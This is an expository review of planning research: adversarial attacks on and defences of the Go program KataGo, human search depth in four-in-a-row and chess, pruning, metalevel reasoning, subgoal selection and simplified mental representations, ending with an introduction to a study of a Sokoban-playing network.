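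In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained a program purely to beat KataGo. This *adversary* started with random weights and played against a fixed copy of KataGo, the *victim*, learning only from its own moves. It could run the victim's network on any position but could not read the network's weights. When the adversary's search reached the victim's turn, it drew the move from the victim's policy. The researchers first trained the adversary against weak early versions of KataGo, moved to stronger ones as it improved, then gradually increased how much the victim searched.

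The first adversary won 99.9% of games against KataGo when KataGo played without search. It got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead on points. The researchers blocked this with a hand-written rule and trained a new adversary, which used a *cyclic attack*. The adversary builds a small group, KataGo surrounds it with a ring of stones, and the adversary then surrounds and captures the ring. KataGo typically predicts a win with over 99% confidence for most of the game, often until one move before it loses the ring.

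| Victim's visits per move | Adversary's win rate | Games |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 100% | 1,000 |
| 4,096 | 97.3% | 1,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 82% | 50 |
| 10,000,000 | 72% | 50 |

At ten million visits, one move takes over an hour on high-end consumer hardware. Training the adversary took substantial computing power, about 14% of what went into KataGo, yet human amateurs beat it and it ranked as a novice on a public server. One of the researchers, an expert player, learned the attack from the adversary's games and won 14 out of 15 games against a KataGo bot on the same server. He also won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start, normally an overwhelming advantage.

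### What more search repairs

The fall from 97.3% to 72% suggests that search helps, but some of it could have occurred because the adversary always modelled its victim as playing without search, which became less accurate the more KataGo searched. To separate these two explanations, Wang and colleagues took ten positions from games KataGo had lost at 1,600 visits, each at the last point where a correct move would still have won, and had KataGo search them for longer. It ranked a winning move first in two of the ten at 5,000 visits, five at 50,000, seven at 250,000 and eight at 500,000.

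So search corrects many of the network's errors, but it works less well against an adversary trained to beat KataGo. In 25 games that an earlier adversary won against a low-search KataGo, the decisive mistake came an average of 6.4 moves before the capture. In 25 games that the final adversary won against KataGo with ten million visits, the average was 8.4 moves. The researchers also took five positions from games KataGo had lost at a million visits and let it search each with a billion. It chose a losing move in all five. They picked these positions because search had already failed there, so the result gives little indication of how common such positions are, but it shows that KataGo can still make the error with a thousand times more search.

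If a simulation stops before the capture, the network scores the final position as nearly won, and averaging thousands of such scores doesn't correct the error. The policy can make this worse by sending few simulations to the moves that expose the danger. A reader commenting on *Beyond the Board*, a post about the attacks, similarly suggested that the capture may be too far ahead for the network to detect, and that the moves leading to it may score so low that the search seldom follows them. Nobody has shown that this is the full explanation.

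With unlimited search, KataGo would never make a mistake, whatever its network predicted, because it would reach the end of every line. In practice, it corrects an error only if its simulations reach positions that the network evaluates correctly. A* needed only one step to find that the road from A was long, but KataGo may have to search past eight or more moves, with many alternatives at each, while its own estimates direct most of the simulations elsewhere.

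An evaluator can therefore be accurate enough for superhuman play and still be badly wrong in positions an opponent can create. KataGo's users had relied on it since 2019, but as far as the researchers knew, nobody had exploited these weaknesses until an opponent was trained to look for them. The experiments do not show that a planner searching alone would find the errors in its own evaluator as reliably as that opponent did, although KataGo did complete the rings itself by choosing moves that its network overrated.

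### Attempts at defence

KataGo's developer, David Wu, responded in December 2022 by starting a small share of self-play games from positions with cyclic groups. The retrained networks defended well against the original adversary. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) then trained new adversaries against these networks and tested two further defences. In the first, KataGo and an adversary took turns training against each other for nine rounds. The second replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which combines information from small neighbourhoods of the board, with a vision transformer, which can relate distant points directly.

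| Victim | Visits per move | Win rate of a new cyclic adversary |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo of May 2024, trained on cyclic positions | 4,096 | 75% |
| The same | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | 4,096 | 59% |
| The same | 65,536 | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

The defences made attacks harder, and search helped much more against some adversaries than others. Tseng and colleagues trained one adversary with less than 5% of the computing power used for the nine-round victim. It won 81% of games when the victim used 512 visits, but only 4% at 4,096. Another adversary, which did not use a ring, beat KataGo's December 2023 network in 91% of games at 512 visits. It induced the network to give away two stones that the network could not then win back because of the rule against repeating positions. This attack also weakened as the victim searched more.

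The transformer result calls for more caution because that network had far less training than KataGo, and its adversary used more than four times as much computing power as the network. Still, the original adversary, which had never played against it, won 2.5% of games against it at 512 visits. *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2024) presents a network that combines convolutional and transformer layers. It was more robust on a set of cyclic positions but remained vulnerable.

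Tseng and colleagues conclude that convolution is not the cause, and think self-play is a more likely one. A program that plays only against copies of itself may rarely reach the positions it misjudges, so its evaluator has little chance to learn from them. Training on examples has not yet fixed the weakness, because the victims learned to handle the rings they had seen but failed on rings with a different shape or a different group inside. These variations hardly matter to human players, since an amateur can defend against all three attacks in the table by capturing the small group inside the ring before the ring itself is captured. Against the adversary that won 81% of games at 512 visits, an amateur only has to avoid filling the last empty point next to their own stones.

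## How far ahead people search: four-in-a-row and related experiments

Psychologists can't count the positions a person examines before each move, as KataGo's users can with the program, so they estimate how far ahead people search from the moves they choose, the time they take and where they look. Researchers have struggled to build models that predict individual players' moves in chess because the game is so complex. Most laboratory planning tasks, however, are too simple, because they end after a few steps and so skilled planners can't look further ahead than beginners.

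To avoid both problems, *Expertise increases planning depth in human gameplay* (van Opheusden, Kuperwajs and colleagues, 2023) used a game of intermediate complexity. Two players take turns placing pieces on a 4 × 9 board, and the first to get four in a row horizontally, vertically or diagonally wins. The rules are simple, but there are about 1.2 × 10^16 positions in which the game is not over.

### How the model chooses a move

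The researchers wrote a program that is meant to choose moves as people do. Its evaluator scores a position s by counting patterns:

V(s) = w_centre · centre(s) + Σ w_i · (black_i(s) − white_i(s)) + noise.

The centre term increases as black's pieces get closer to the middle of the board relative to white's. The other terms count each player's patterns of four types, where type i has weight w_i: two adjacent pieces with room to complete a row, two separated pieces with room to do so, three pieces with the fourth square empty, and a finished row. The model also rescales the contribution of patterns belonging to the player whose turn it is, because that player can complete a three and win immediately, whereas the opponent's three can still be blocked.

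Starting from the current position, the model builds a decision tree by repeating four steps:

1. Follow the moves that currently look best for each player until reaching a position with no branches yet.
2. Add every legal move from that position and score the results.
3. Prune the weak branches, which means discarding any move that scores worse than the best one by more than a fixed threshold.
4. Update the earlier positions, giving each the highest value among its branches if it is black's turn and the lowest if it is white's.

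This is a form of *best-first search*. Suppose black has two possible moves, scored 2.3 and 1.8. The model searches the first move further, and white's replies lead to positions worth 0.3, 4.8 and 5.2. White would pick the reply worth 0.3, so the value of black's first move drops from 2.3 to 0.3, and the model searches the second move next. After each round, the search stops with a fixed probability.

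The model is also designed to make mistakes. Before searching, it randomly drops some features, so it might ignore a diagonal three in a row throughout the tree. It also adds random noise to every score and occasionally plays a random move. Dropped features can cause gross blunders, because the model prunes before it checks whether a move has won the game. The researchers included feature dropping because people sometimes overlook an immediate win or fail to block one. In most eye-tracking examples of such oversights, the player never looked at the square they should have chosen. Someone inferring a player's goals from one of these moves might wrongly conclude that the player did not want to win.

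Apart from the occasional random move, the model uses argmax, choosing the highest-scoring immediate move among those that survived pruning. The evaluator that scores these moves is noisy and may miss something, so the model's choices vary from one game to the next, much as they would under softmax sampling. If each move's score received independent noise from a Gumbel distribution, argmax and softmax would give identical choice probabilities. None of the alternative models in the study replaced the final argmax with sampling, so the fit to people's moves does not show that people maximise.

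### How well it fits

Forty people played against each other with no time limit. The researchers fitted the model's ten parameters to each person separately, then tested the model on moves they had left out of the fitting. It predicted 40.8% of them correctly, compared with 5.6% for a random guess when half the board is empty.

An earlier version of the paper, *Revealing the impact of expertise on human planning* (van Opheusden, Galbiati and colleagues, 2021), also compares the model with 22 alternatives. Removing the search tree, feature dropping or any of the patterns made the fit considerably worse. So did giving everyone the weights that best match the true value of positions, which suggests that people misjudge positions in their own ways. A Monte Carlo tree search, which scored positions by playing out simulated games, also fitted poorly. But a version of the original model that searched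 every branch to the same depth fitted almost as well as the original. The data therefore support some kind of tree search with an imperfect evaluator, but provide little evidence about the order in which people explore the tree.

Another weakness of evidence from choices alone is that a player with a very good evaluator might, like the chess program of Ruoss and colleagues, choose moves that seem to require looking ahead without explicit search. Van Opheusden and colleagues did not test this possibility, because they kept the same simple evaluator when they removed the search tree.

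Other measurements make it less likely. The researchers tracked the eyes of ten players and compared the squares they looked at with those the model visited in its search. The correlation averaged 0.54, although they had fitted the model only to the players' moves. After they added a rule that stops the search when the choice is unlikely to change, the size of the model's tree also predicted how long people took to move, with an average correlation of 0.35. Both correlations leave much unexplained, but a model fitted to moves might have predicted neither measure. The researchers also had 30 observers watch short sequences of moves and judge whether people or the model had produced them. The observers were right 55.4% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

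### What changes with practice

*Planning depth* in this study is the length of the line of best moves in the model's tree, counting both players' moves. To test whether planning depth grows with experience, the researchers had 30 people play against computer opponents in five sessions totalling about three and a half hours. Their playing strength rose by about 90 Elo points. A second group of 30 played with limits of 5, 10 or 20 seconds per move. The researchers also analysed the play of 1,000 mobile app users who had each played at least 100 games.

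| Measure | Over five laboratory sessions | With longer time limits | Over 100 games on the app |
|---|---|---|---|
| Playing strength | Rose | No clear change | Rose |
| Planning depth | Rose | Rose | Rose |
| Share of features dropped | Fell | Rose | Fell |
| Accuracy of feature weights | Fell slightly | No clear change | Rose |

In the laboratory, planning depth grew by about a quarter of a move per session, or one move over the whole experiment. Van Opheusden and colleagues attribute roughly 36 points of the 90-point Elo gain to deeper search and 46 to fewer dropped features. People moved slightly faster in later sessions, so slower play does not explain the extra depth. With longer time limits, people searched deeper but played no better, apparently because they also dropped more features.

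The increase in search depth with practice is more reliable than the estimates of depth. The model fits individual players best with a depth of four to six moves, which is more than players say they look ahead and more than some earlier studies found. One reason is that the model stops searching at random times, so it often continues after its choice has settled. A rule that stops earlier gives lower estimates, but researchers cannot determine from people's moves exactly how early it should stop. Noise also accumulates along each branch, so only the first few moves amount to a definite plan. The increase with practice held across different stopping thresholds and the alternative models. The researchers acknowledge, however, that they cannot rule out players using patterns that the model lacks.

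### Deeper search or better pattern recognition?

Chess psychologists have argued for decades over what makes experts better. Kuperwajs and colleagues trace the dispute to Adriaan de Groot, who in 1946 gave players chess positions and asked them to think aloud while choosing a move. He found no differences between stronger and weaker players. But when he asked players to reconstruct positions from memory, the stronger ones placed more pieces correctly. In 1973, William Chase and Herbert Simon added scrambled positions, many of them illegal. Players reconstructed these less well than legal ones, so Chase and Simon proposed that players remember positions as small familiar patterns, or *chunks*.

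On this account, an expert need not search further than a beginner, because familiar patterns bring good moves to mind and help the expert judge a position. Some later studies also found no difference in search between experts and novices, but others found one. Experimenters used time pressure and counting backwards to disrupt search while leaving pattern recognition intact, and both hurt experts' play more than novices'. One compromise is that novices become experts by searching deeper, but pattern recognition distinguishes grandmasters from experts.

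Van Opheusden and colleagues also tested memory by showing board positions for ten seconds to 19 people from the practice experiment and 19 who had never played. The practised players were better at reconstructing the patterns that the model uses. In one example position, 84% of them reproduced a three in a row correctly, compared with 42% of the newcomers. The researchers suggest that practice sharpens people's perception of these patterns, so they can evaluate more positions in the same time and search deeper. If so, pattern recognition and deeper search are compatible explanations. The experiment did not test whether one causes the other, and its "experts" had only a few hours' practice. Four-in-a-row also has few patterns to learn, and the researchers expect knowledge of patterns to matter more in chess.

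### Cutting off branches after a loss

The model's pruning draws on an experiment by Huys, Eshel and colleagues (2012), *Bonsai Trees in Your Head*. The experiment tested whether people cut off branches even though they seldom have the guarantee that lets A* rule out routes safely.

Participants moved between six boxes on a screen. From each box, two buttons led to two other boxes, and each move won or lost a fixed number of points. Participants had to plan two to eight moves to get the highest total. Some moves carried a large loss of 70, 100 or 140 points, depending on the group, and a gain of 140 could follow. Refusing to look past a loss of 140 did not reduce the total a participant could reach, because an equally good sequence always avoided it, but refusing to look past a loss of 70 could, because losing 70 and then gaining 140 leaves a net gain of 70.

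Cutting off a branch saves a lot of work. Three choices in a row between two buttons make a tree of 14 branches. If the first press of one button brings a large loss and the planner stops searching there, the planner skips the six branches that follow it.

Huys and colleagues modelled this by giving the planner a probability p of abandoning a line after each move:

value of a move = points from the move + (1 − p) × value of the best continuation.

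For the loss of 70 followed by a gain of 140, this gives −70 + (1 − p) × 140. If the alternative is worth nothing, the planner accepts the loss only when p is below one half. The researchers fitted one p for large losses and another for all other moves. This model fitted people's choices better than one with a single p, even after a statistical penalty for the extra parameter, because people were more likely to stop searching after a large loss. The effect remained when the researchers allowed for people disliking losses more than they like gains.

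People chose the best sequence less often when it led through a large loss, including in the groups where avoiding the loss meant earning fewer points. They could overcome this tendency in short problems. In one three-move problem with a smaller loss, they accepted the loss to reach a later gain, but they tended to avoid it when the same three moves came at the end of a five-move problem.

Huys and colleagues conclude that a large loss stops the search by reflex, whether or not stopping is worthwhile. In support, they found that fitting each group separately did not improve the model enough to justify the extra parameters. This evidence is fairly weak because it could miss modest differences between the groups, and the short problems show that people can resist any such reflex.

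Pruning also does not explain everything people did. A model that searched the whole tree predicted 77% of choices. The best model predicted 91%, but besides pruning it included a learned attraction to boxes that had usually been followed by rewards. In one situation, people accepted a loss of 20 about 90% of the time when it led to a large gain, and still accepted it about 40% of the time when it was their last move and the gain was out of reach.

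### When more thinking is not worth it

Searching every branch also takes time and effort. On the *metalevel* view, what to think about next and when to stop are themselves decisions, with benefits and drawbacks. Callaway and colleagues used this idea to analyse the route-planning task described earlier, in which people uncovered hidden gains and losses. The task had six routes of three steps each. Every location hid −10, −5, +5 or +10 points with equal probability, and people lost one point for each location they uncovered.

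Suppose the best route found so far is worth 5 points. Another route has one hidden location and two visible ones whose values cancel out. Uncovering the hidden location has a one in four chance of revealing +10, which would make that route 5 points better than the first. Otherwise the planner keeps the first route. The expected gain is 5 / 4 = 1.25 points, so the click is worth the 1 point charged for it, but would not be worth 2. If the first route were already worth 10, the other route could not beat it, and even a click with a very small charge would be wasted.

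In general, let b be what the planner knows. Q*(b, c) is the expected final score after making click c and continuing in the best possible way, minus the cost of clicking. The planner should continue as long as

max over c of Q*(b, c) > max over routes r of E[total of r | b].

The right-hand side is what the planner expects to earn by stopping now and taking the best-looking route. The planner therefore ends by choosing the highest-scoring of all six routes, although the scores are partly guesses. In practice, the optimal strategy looks much like satisficing with a threshold that falls as the planner uncovers more locations. Simon had suggested lowering the threshold when no option meets it, but here it falls because of the cost of further search.

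People's thresholds also fell as they clicked, though less regularly. On average they earned 6.54 points per problem, about 70% of the optimal strategy's 9.33. In 98.6% of problems they took the best route given what they had uncovered, so nearly all the shortfall came from how they gathered information. When they departed from the optimal strategy, they stopped too early 28.3% of the time, stopped too late 6.3% of the time, and otherwise clicked on the wrong location. Stopping early might be reasonable if clicking also took effort, which the model leaves out. They also preferred to uncover the first step of a route, a bias absent from the optimal strategy. Callaway and colleagues suggest that imagining later steps may take more effort.

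Working out the best way to think can take more computation than solving the original problem. Callaway and colleagues could find an exact solution because their problem had only six routes. People presumably rely on something simpler. One proposal is that they search to a certain depth and then use values learned from past experience for whatever lies beyond. According to Kuperwajs and colleagues, this scheme reproduces several results from Huys and colleagues' task, including how time pressure affects search depth.

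### When chess players take their time

The metalevel view predicts that people will think longer when thinking helps more. Russek, Acosta-Kane and colleagues (2025), in *Time Spent Thinking in Online Chess Reflects the Value of Computation*, tested this on about 12.5 million games from the website Lichess. They used the chess engine Stockfish to choose a move in each position, once with a search one move deep and once with a search 15 moves deep. They measured the value of thinking in a position by how much better the deeper search's move was, so the value was zero when both searches chose the same move.

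Players spent more time on positions where deeper search helped more, and the effect was greater in stronger players. Skill may therefore include knowing when to search, as well as searching deeper or recognising more patterns. Because players cannot know exactly what a search will reveal before doing it, Russek and colleagues recalculated the benefit of search using only information available to the player at the time. Time spent was more strongly related to this recalculated benefit.

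Stockfish is an imperfect stand-in for a person, since it predicts only 35 to 40% of human moves. Averaging over millions of games only partly solves this problem. Players may also decide how long to think from cues such as an exposed king, without estimating the benefit of thinking. Russek and colleagues accept this possibility. They claim that players think for about as long as they would if they compared the costs and benefits, not that players actually make this comparison.

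### Planning without searching a tree

Some theories explain flexible choices without a search at the moment of decision. One relies on the *successor representation*, a store of predictions about which states tend to follow each action. If M(a, s) is the number of times the planner expects to visit state s after action a, and R(s) is the reward there, then

value of a = Σ M(a, s) · R(s), summed over all states s.

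Suppose someone leaving a station by the north exit expects to pass a café 0.9 times and a bank 0.1 times. The figures for the south exit are 0.2 and 0.8. If the café is worth 10 and the bank nothing, the north exit scores 9 and the south exit 2. If the person needs cash instead, so that the bank is worth 10 and the café nothing, the scores become 1 and 8. The person switches exits at once without imagining either walk. But if the street to the café closes, the stored predictions are wrong until experience or further computation corrects them.

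In this method, the candidates are single actions, and there is no plan. Kuperwajs and colleagues place it at one end of a range, with step-by-step simulation at the other. In between are methods that jump several steps at once, including some that split a task into parts. Stored predictions suit familiar surroundings better than four-in-a-row, where most mid-game positions are new to the player. To work there, the predictions would have to apply to types of position rather than individual ones.

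Brain recordings give some support to step-by-step simulation. Kuperwajs and colleagues describe experiments in which rats paused at a fork in a maze, and cells that normally respond to locations along the paths ahead became active in sequence. In people, researchers have found fast sequences, with 40 to 200 milliseconds between steps, and a slower process that takes about 800 milliseconds per state. It is not yet clear whether the two have different functions. Similar activity occurs when people receive a reward or rest between trials, so they may do some of the simulation in advance and store the results.

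*Planning as inference* replaces "which plan scores highest?" with "if this turns out well, which plan did I probably follow?" By Bayes' rule,

P(plan | success) ∝ P(success | plan) × P(plan).

P(plan) is how likely the person was to follow the plan before considering its merits, for example out of habit. If the chance of success is proportional to exp(score / T) and all plans are equally likely beforehand, the result is the same as softmax. In the airport example, softmax with T = 10 gives the train 84%. If the traveller takes a taxi 80% of the time and each of the other options 10%, the result is 51% for the taxi and 47% for the train. Habit makes the usual choice more likely, much as the policy in AlphaZero favours some moves over others.

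Kuperwajs and colleagues describe a test in which people made a series of choices through a small decision tree of items they had previously ranked by desirability. People's behaviour fit a model in which evidence builds up noisily for every path at once until one path reaches a threshold. Such a model needs no order of search. This is feasible when there are only a few paths, but in four-in-a-row the model would first need a way to select which paths to consider.

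## How people choose subgoals

A planner with the right subgoals has far less to search. The General Problem Solver derived its subgoals from a table that its programmers wrote, but people have to find their own. In *Humans decompose tasks by trading off utility and computational cost*, Correa, Ho and colleagues (2023) propose that people choose subgoals that let them plan with little computation without making the plan much worse. They call the theory *resource-rational task decomposition*.

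### Three nested choices

In their example, someone leaving work has to post a letter. They seldom walk from work to the post office, but they know a café on the way from which the rest of the route is easy to work out. The theory divides their planning into three levels:

- *task decomposition*, which selects a set of places, such as the café, to use as possible subgoals for every journey in the area;
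- *subtask-level planning*, which picks the subgoals for this journey and puts them in order;
- *action-level planning*, which finds the streets that lead to the next subgoal.

The score at each level depends on the level below. At the bottom, a search algorithm looks for a plan π from state s to subgoal z and takes time t to find it. The value of aiming for z is

R(s, z) = Σ P(π, t | s, z) · (−|π| − t),

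where |π| is the length of the plan and the sum runs over everything the algorithm might do. One extra step of walking counts as much as one extra step of thinking. At the middle level, the planner heading for goal g chooses the next subgoal from the set Z, or goes straight to g:

V(s) = max over z in Z or z = g of [R(s, z) + V(z)], with V(g) = 0.

The value of a set of subgoals Z is the average of V(s) over all the journeys the person might have to make, and the best set is the one with the highest average.

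### Five rooms

Suppose a building has rooms A and B on the left, rooms C and D on the right, and a hall between them. Each room has one door to the other room on its side and one to the hall. Someone in A wants to get to C. As they plan, they can picture only the doors out of the room they are thinking about.

Suppose the person uses *iterative deepening*, which searches one step ahead, then starts again and searches two steps ahead, and so on. It resembles the progressive deepening that de Groot observed in chess players. The search first checks B and the hall, which are one step from A, and neither is C. It then starts again and checks four more rooms on average before it reaches C, for a total of six checks. If the person aims for the hall first, finding it takes 1.5 checks on average, because it is one of A's two neighbours. Finding C from there takes 2.5 on average, because C is one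 of the hall's four neighbours. The route is two steps long either way, so the value rises from −(2 + 6) = −8 to −(2 + 4) = −6.

The same subgoal doesn't help other algorithms. *Breadth-first search* visits states in order of distance and records the states it has visited, so it never checks the same one twice. A *random walk* picks doors at random until it reaches the goal.

| Algorithm | Average checks, A to C directly | Average checks, via the hall |
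|---|---|---|
| Iterative deepening | 6 | 4 |
| Breadth-first search | 3.5 | 4 |
| Random walk | 8 | 8 |

Correa and colleagues found that on a larger grid, a subgoal at the midpoint helped breadth-first search too, but made the random walk worse because the walk could otherwise have reached the goal without passing through that point. The best subgoals therefore depend on both the layout and how the planner searches.

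The top level covers all twenty journeys between two different rooms. With iterative deepening, their average value is −4.9 without a subgoal and −4.1 with the hall as the subgoal. Using any other room as the subgoal leaves the average at −4.9, because aiming for that room first doesn't improve the value of any journey. The hall is a *bottleneck*, the only link between two parts of the building, and most theories would predict that people choose it as a subgoal.

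Choosing the state with the highest *betweenness centrality* is a much simpler rule that also selects the hall. A state's betweenness centrality is the share of shortest paths that include it, averaged over all starts and goals. If paths that begin or end in a room count as including it, the hall is on 16 of the 20 shortest paths and each of the other rooms is on eight. This calculation does not take into account how long any search takes.

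### Asking 806 people for their subgoals

Theories are hard to tell apart on layouts with an obvious bottleneck, so Correa and colleagues used networks with less obvious structure. They listed all 11,117 ways to connect eight states, kept the 1,676 that suited the experiment, and drew 30 at random. Each participant learned one of these networks by moving between eight icons. The icons appeared in a circle in random order, so distance on the screen did not indicate distance in the network. During a journey, participants saw only the connections from their current position, but they saw the full map after every four journeys.

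After 60 journeys, each participant answered questions about ten pairs of locations at least three steps apart. The researchers first asked for a location the person would visit along the way, then asked about the same pairs again using the word "subgoal". Finally, they asked which location the person would choose for instant teleportation. Of the 952 people who finished, the researchers included the 806 who had navigated efficiently enough.

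The table gives each model's improvement over random choice in predicting the answers, on a statistical scale where higher is better.

| Model | "Subgoal" question | "Along the way" question | Teleportation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Betweenness centrality | 5,598 | 4,666 | 307 |
| Correa's theory, iterative deepening | 5,183 | 3,941 | 156 |
| Correa's theory, breadth-first search | 4,413 | 3,403 | 55 |
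| Solway and colleagues: most compact description of good routes | 3,930 | 3,073 | 114 |
| Tomov and colleagues: tightly connected groups | 3,679 | 3,056 | 102 |
| Most-visited states | 3,223 | 2,673 | 103 |
| Correa's theory, random walk | 687 | 1,822 | 40 |

The version with iterative deepening beat both rival theories. Correa and colleagues preregistered its comparison with Solway's theory, so they did not pick the winning algorithm afterwards. However, the rivals may have been at a disadvantage because both divide a network into groups of states, and the researchers had to convert these groups into subgoals without an agreed method. The model from *Discovery of hierarchical representations for efficient planning*, by Tomov and colleagues, divides networks into groups with few connections between them, and on some networks it placed the boundary between groups away from the obvious bottleneck.

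It is also uncertain how closely the answers reflect planning. People who named subgoals more often had taken shorter routes, but that may be because they had learned the network better. When a journey had several equally short routes, people had gone through the location they later named 75.4% of the time, compared with 70.5% if they had picked among those routes at random. The instructions also suggested setting subgoals. *Gaze dynamics prior to navigation support hierarchical planning* reviews other evidence that people divide up space. In one maze experiment, people choosing between two paths of equal length preferred the one that crossed fewer boundaries between clusters of locations.

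### The heuristic fits better than the theory

Betweenness centrality predicted people's answers better than the full theory on all three questions, although it contains no search algorithm. Correa and colleagues interpret it as an approximation to their theory that takes less computation. Across the 11,117 networks, its predictions correlated closely with those of the theory's iterative-deepening version, but the researchers know of no proof that connects the two. Finding the theory's best set of subgoals by brute force would take more computation than the subgoals saved, so people must be using some shortcut.

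But calculating betweenness centrality exactly also takes a lot of computation, because it requires the shortest paths between every pair of states. People could estimate it by remembering which states they pass through most often. The researchers tested this by adding short journeys that evened out how often each state was visited. The most-visited states then predicted people's answers less well than either betweenness or the theory did, so nobody yet knows how people identify central states. The results also fit another explanation, in which people favour states that are on the way to many others and reduce search only as a side effect.

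### Cutting a sequence into fragments

In the networks, each subgoal was a place. People can also divide a sequence of moves, planning the first few and then the rest. Huys, Lally and colleagues (2015) studied this in *Interplay of approximate planning strategies*, using a task like the one in which people stopped searching after a large loss. Participants started at a random location and planned three to five moves. Most moves gained or lost a little, three lost 70 points, and one gained 140. As Daniel et al. (2015) point out in a commentary, *How to divide and conquer the world one step at a time*, nobody told participants how to plan, so the researchers could observe which shortcuts they chose.

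With two options at each move, the tree for five moves has 62 branches. Planning three moves and then two requires only 14 + 6 = 20. People divided their sequences at points that reduced calculation nearly as much as possible. Within each fragment, they pruned after large losses, as in the earlier task. They also stored sequences from earlier searches and reused them as single units, and different people favoured different sequences.

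Two people who value points the same way and choose the best option within each fragment can still end up with different totals if they divide a sequence of moves at different places. Suppose the best five-move sequence loses 70 points on the third move and gains 140 on the fourth. Someone who plans three moves and then two sees only the loss in the first fragment and avoids it, which may put the gain out of reach. Someone who plans two moves and then three sees the loss and the gain together and accepts both.

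### Subgoals for building a tower

Moves in the networks are reversible, so a poor subgoal costs only time. In *Humans Select Subgoals That Balance Immediate and Future Cognitive Costs*, Binder, Mattar and colleagues (2025) used a task where it can make the goal unreachable. People had to fill the silhouette of a tower on a screen with four kinds of rectangular block, and they could not move a block after placing it. A subgoal was a rectangular part of the silhouette, with the value

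U = P − λ · C,

where P is the proportion of the tower it completes, C is the number of states a best-first search examines to find a way of building it, and λ sets how much planning effort matters.

The researchers first simulated several strategies on 500 towers. Without subgoals, the search examined about 1,340 states per tower on average. A *myopic* strategy that always took the subgoal with the highest U reduced this to 13.6, but it reached a dead end on 68% of towers, typically a gap that no block would fit. A *lookahead* strategy that chose subgoals by the combined value of the next two examined 9.0 states and reached a dead end on 17%. Planning the complete sequence of subgoals reduced the search only slightly more, to 8.6 states.

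These figures don't include the work of choosing the subgoals. The lookahead strategy evaluated 1,141 possible subgoals on average, compared with 111 for the myopic one, and the simulation ran a separate search to measure the difficulty of each. Most of the effort therefore went into deciding which part to build rather than placing blocks. The lookahead strategy would save effort overall only if the planner could judge a subgoal's difficulty without solving it.

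People can judge to some extent which of two subgoals is easier. In one experiment, 80 participants saw pairs of subgoals of equal size and picked the one that looked quicker to complete. They chose the easier one 72.6% of the time, after an average of 6.7 seconds. An earlier group had needed 10.3 seconds to plan how to build one of these subgoals. Because the instructions asked for the easier option, the experiment measures how well people judge difficulty, not whether they prefer easy subgoals.

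In the last experiment, people had to finish the tower. The two subgoals in each pair were about equally easy and equally large, but one left the rest of the tower harder to complete. In two groups of 100 people, models that included later subgoals predicted choices better than the myopic model, which did no better than chance in the second group. The data don't show whether people look one subgoal further or plan the whole sequence, and even the best models left much about people's choices unexplained. About a quarter of participants said they rarely or never thought about later subgoals, and for them the models that looked ahead did not clearly predict choices better.

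Binder and colleagues also acknowledge that they required people to use subgoals and gave them the two options. Van Opheusden and colleagues used search depth, not subgoals, to explain differences between four-in-a-row players, so people may not break every problem into subgoals.

### Leaving things out of the maze

People can also simplify a problem by ignoring parts of it. In *People construct simplified mental representations to plan*, Ho, Abel and colleagues (2022) showed participants mazes on an 11 × 11 grid, each with a cross-shaped wall in the middle and seven other obstacles. Everything was visible, but a person planning a route could leave some obstacles out of account. The researchers call the set that a person includes a *construal*. With seven obstacles there are 2^7 = 128 possible construals, and the value of construal c is

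VOR(c) = U(π_c) − |c|.

Here π_c is the best plan for a maze containing only the obstacles in c, U is how well that plan works in the real maze, and |c| is the number of obstacles included. Suppose the shortest real route takes 14 steps and must go around two obstacles. A construal with only those two obstacles scores −14 − 2 = −16. Including all seven obstacles in the maze produces the same route but scores −21. If the person leaves out one of the two obstacles on the route, the plan may lead into it, and in the model they get stuck there.

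After each of 12 mazes, the 161 participants in the first experiment rated how aware they had been of each obstacle. Ratings were higher for obstacles that the model was more likely to include. But people might notice obstacles just because they are close to the route, so the researchers designed further mazes in which some obstacles far from the best route still affected which route was best. They then tested whether 78 people could remember where the obstacles had been. The model predicted both their accuracy and their confidence. It still predicted both after the researchers allowed for the memories of two control groups, one that saw the same pictures without planning and one that followed a marked trail through the mazes.

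People might instead plan with the full maze and remember whatever they encountered during their search. Ho and colleagues compared their model with ten other predictors, including two search algorithms, distance to bottlenecks and distance to the route. Across nine measures from four experiments with 825 participants, removing their model always caused the largest or second-largest loss of fit. One of these experiments hid the obstacles until people moved the mouse over them, which recorded what people looked at while they were still planning.

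People can also choose how detailed their information is. In a causal-learning experiment in *What Is Worth Representing?* (2026), 70 participants changed a flask's properties and chose at each step how finely to observe the results. They chose the medium level of detail, which was sufficient for the task, 43% of the time, the fine level 38% and the coarse level 19%. They shifted towards the medium level as they went on. The evidence that a person did better on the tasks where they chose well was too weak to be reliable.

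### What happens before a plan gets a score

The person in the five-room building who aims for the hall never compares whole routes from A to C. They find the hall among A's two neighbours, then C among the hall's four. Choosing the hall rules out every route that avoids it, however those routes would have scored. This building has no such routes, but most of the networks in Correa and colleagues' experiment would.

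A simplified maze has the opposite effect. It adds plans, because leaving out an obstacle relaxes the problem and allows routes that the real maze blocks. Unlike A*, which uses the relaxed problem only for an estimate, a person who plans in a simplified maze acts on the relaxed solution itself. They may take the highest-scoring route in their representation and still walk into a wall they left out, even when nothing is wrong with their goal or how they chose.

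These theories still involve maximisation, but at the level of choosing subgoals or construals. Correa and colleagues define the ideal decomposition as an argmax over sets of subgoals, and Ho and colleagues calculate the value of all 128 construals, solving the maze once for each. Both groups present these calculations as a standard to compare people with, not as a description of how people choose. Betweenness centrality fits the data well, which suggests that people choose subgoals by some rougher rule. But the experiments also made the choice easier than it usually is, because participants picked from eight icons, two rectangles or seven obstacles already marked out for them. Someone planning a house move or a research project has to think of possible subgoals before choosing among them.

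## Networks that learned to plan: a Sokoban player and language models

Researchers can read and change any number inside a neural network, so they can inspect its planning much more directly than a person's. In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) inspected the planning of a network that plays the puzzle game Sokoban. The network learned from rewards alone, with no search procedure built into it or, as in AlphaZero, around it. This makes it a useful case for assessing the theoretical argument that training favours search.

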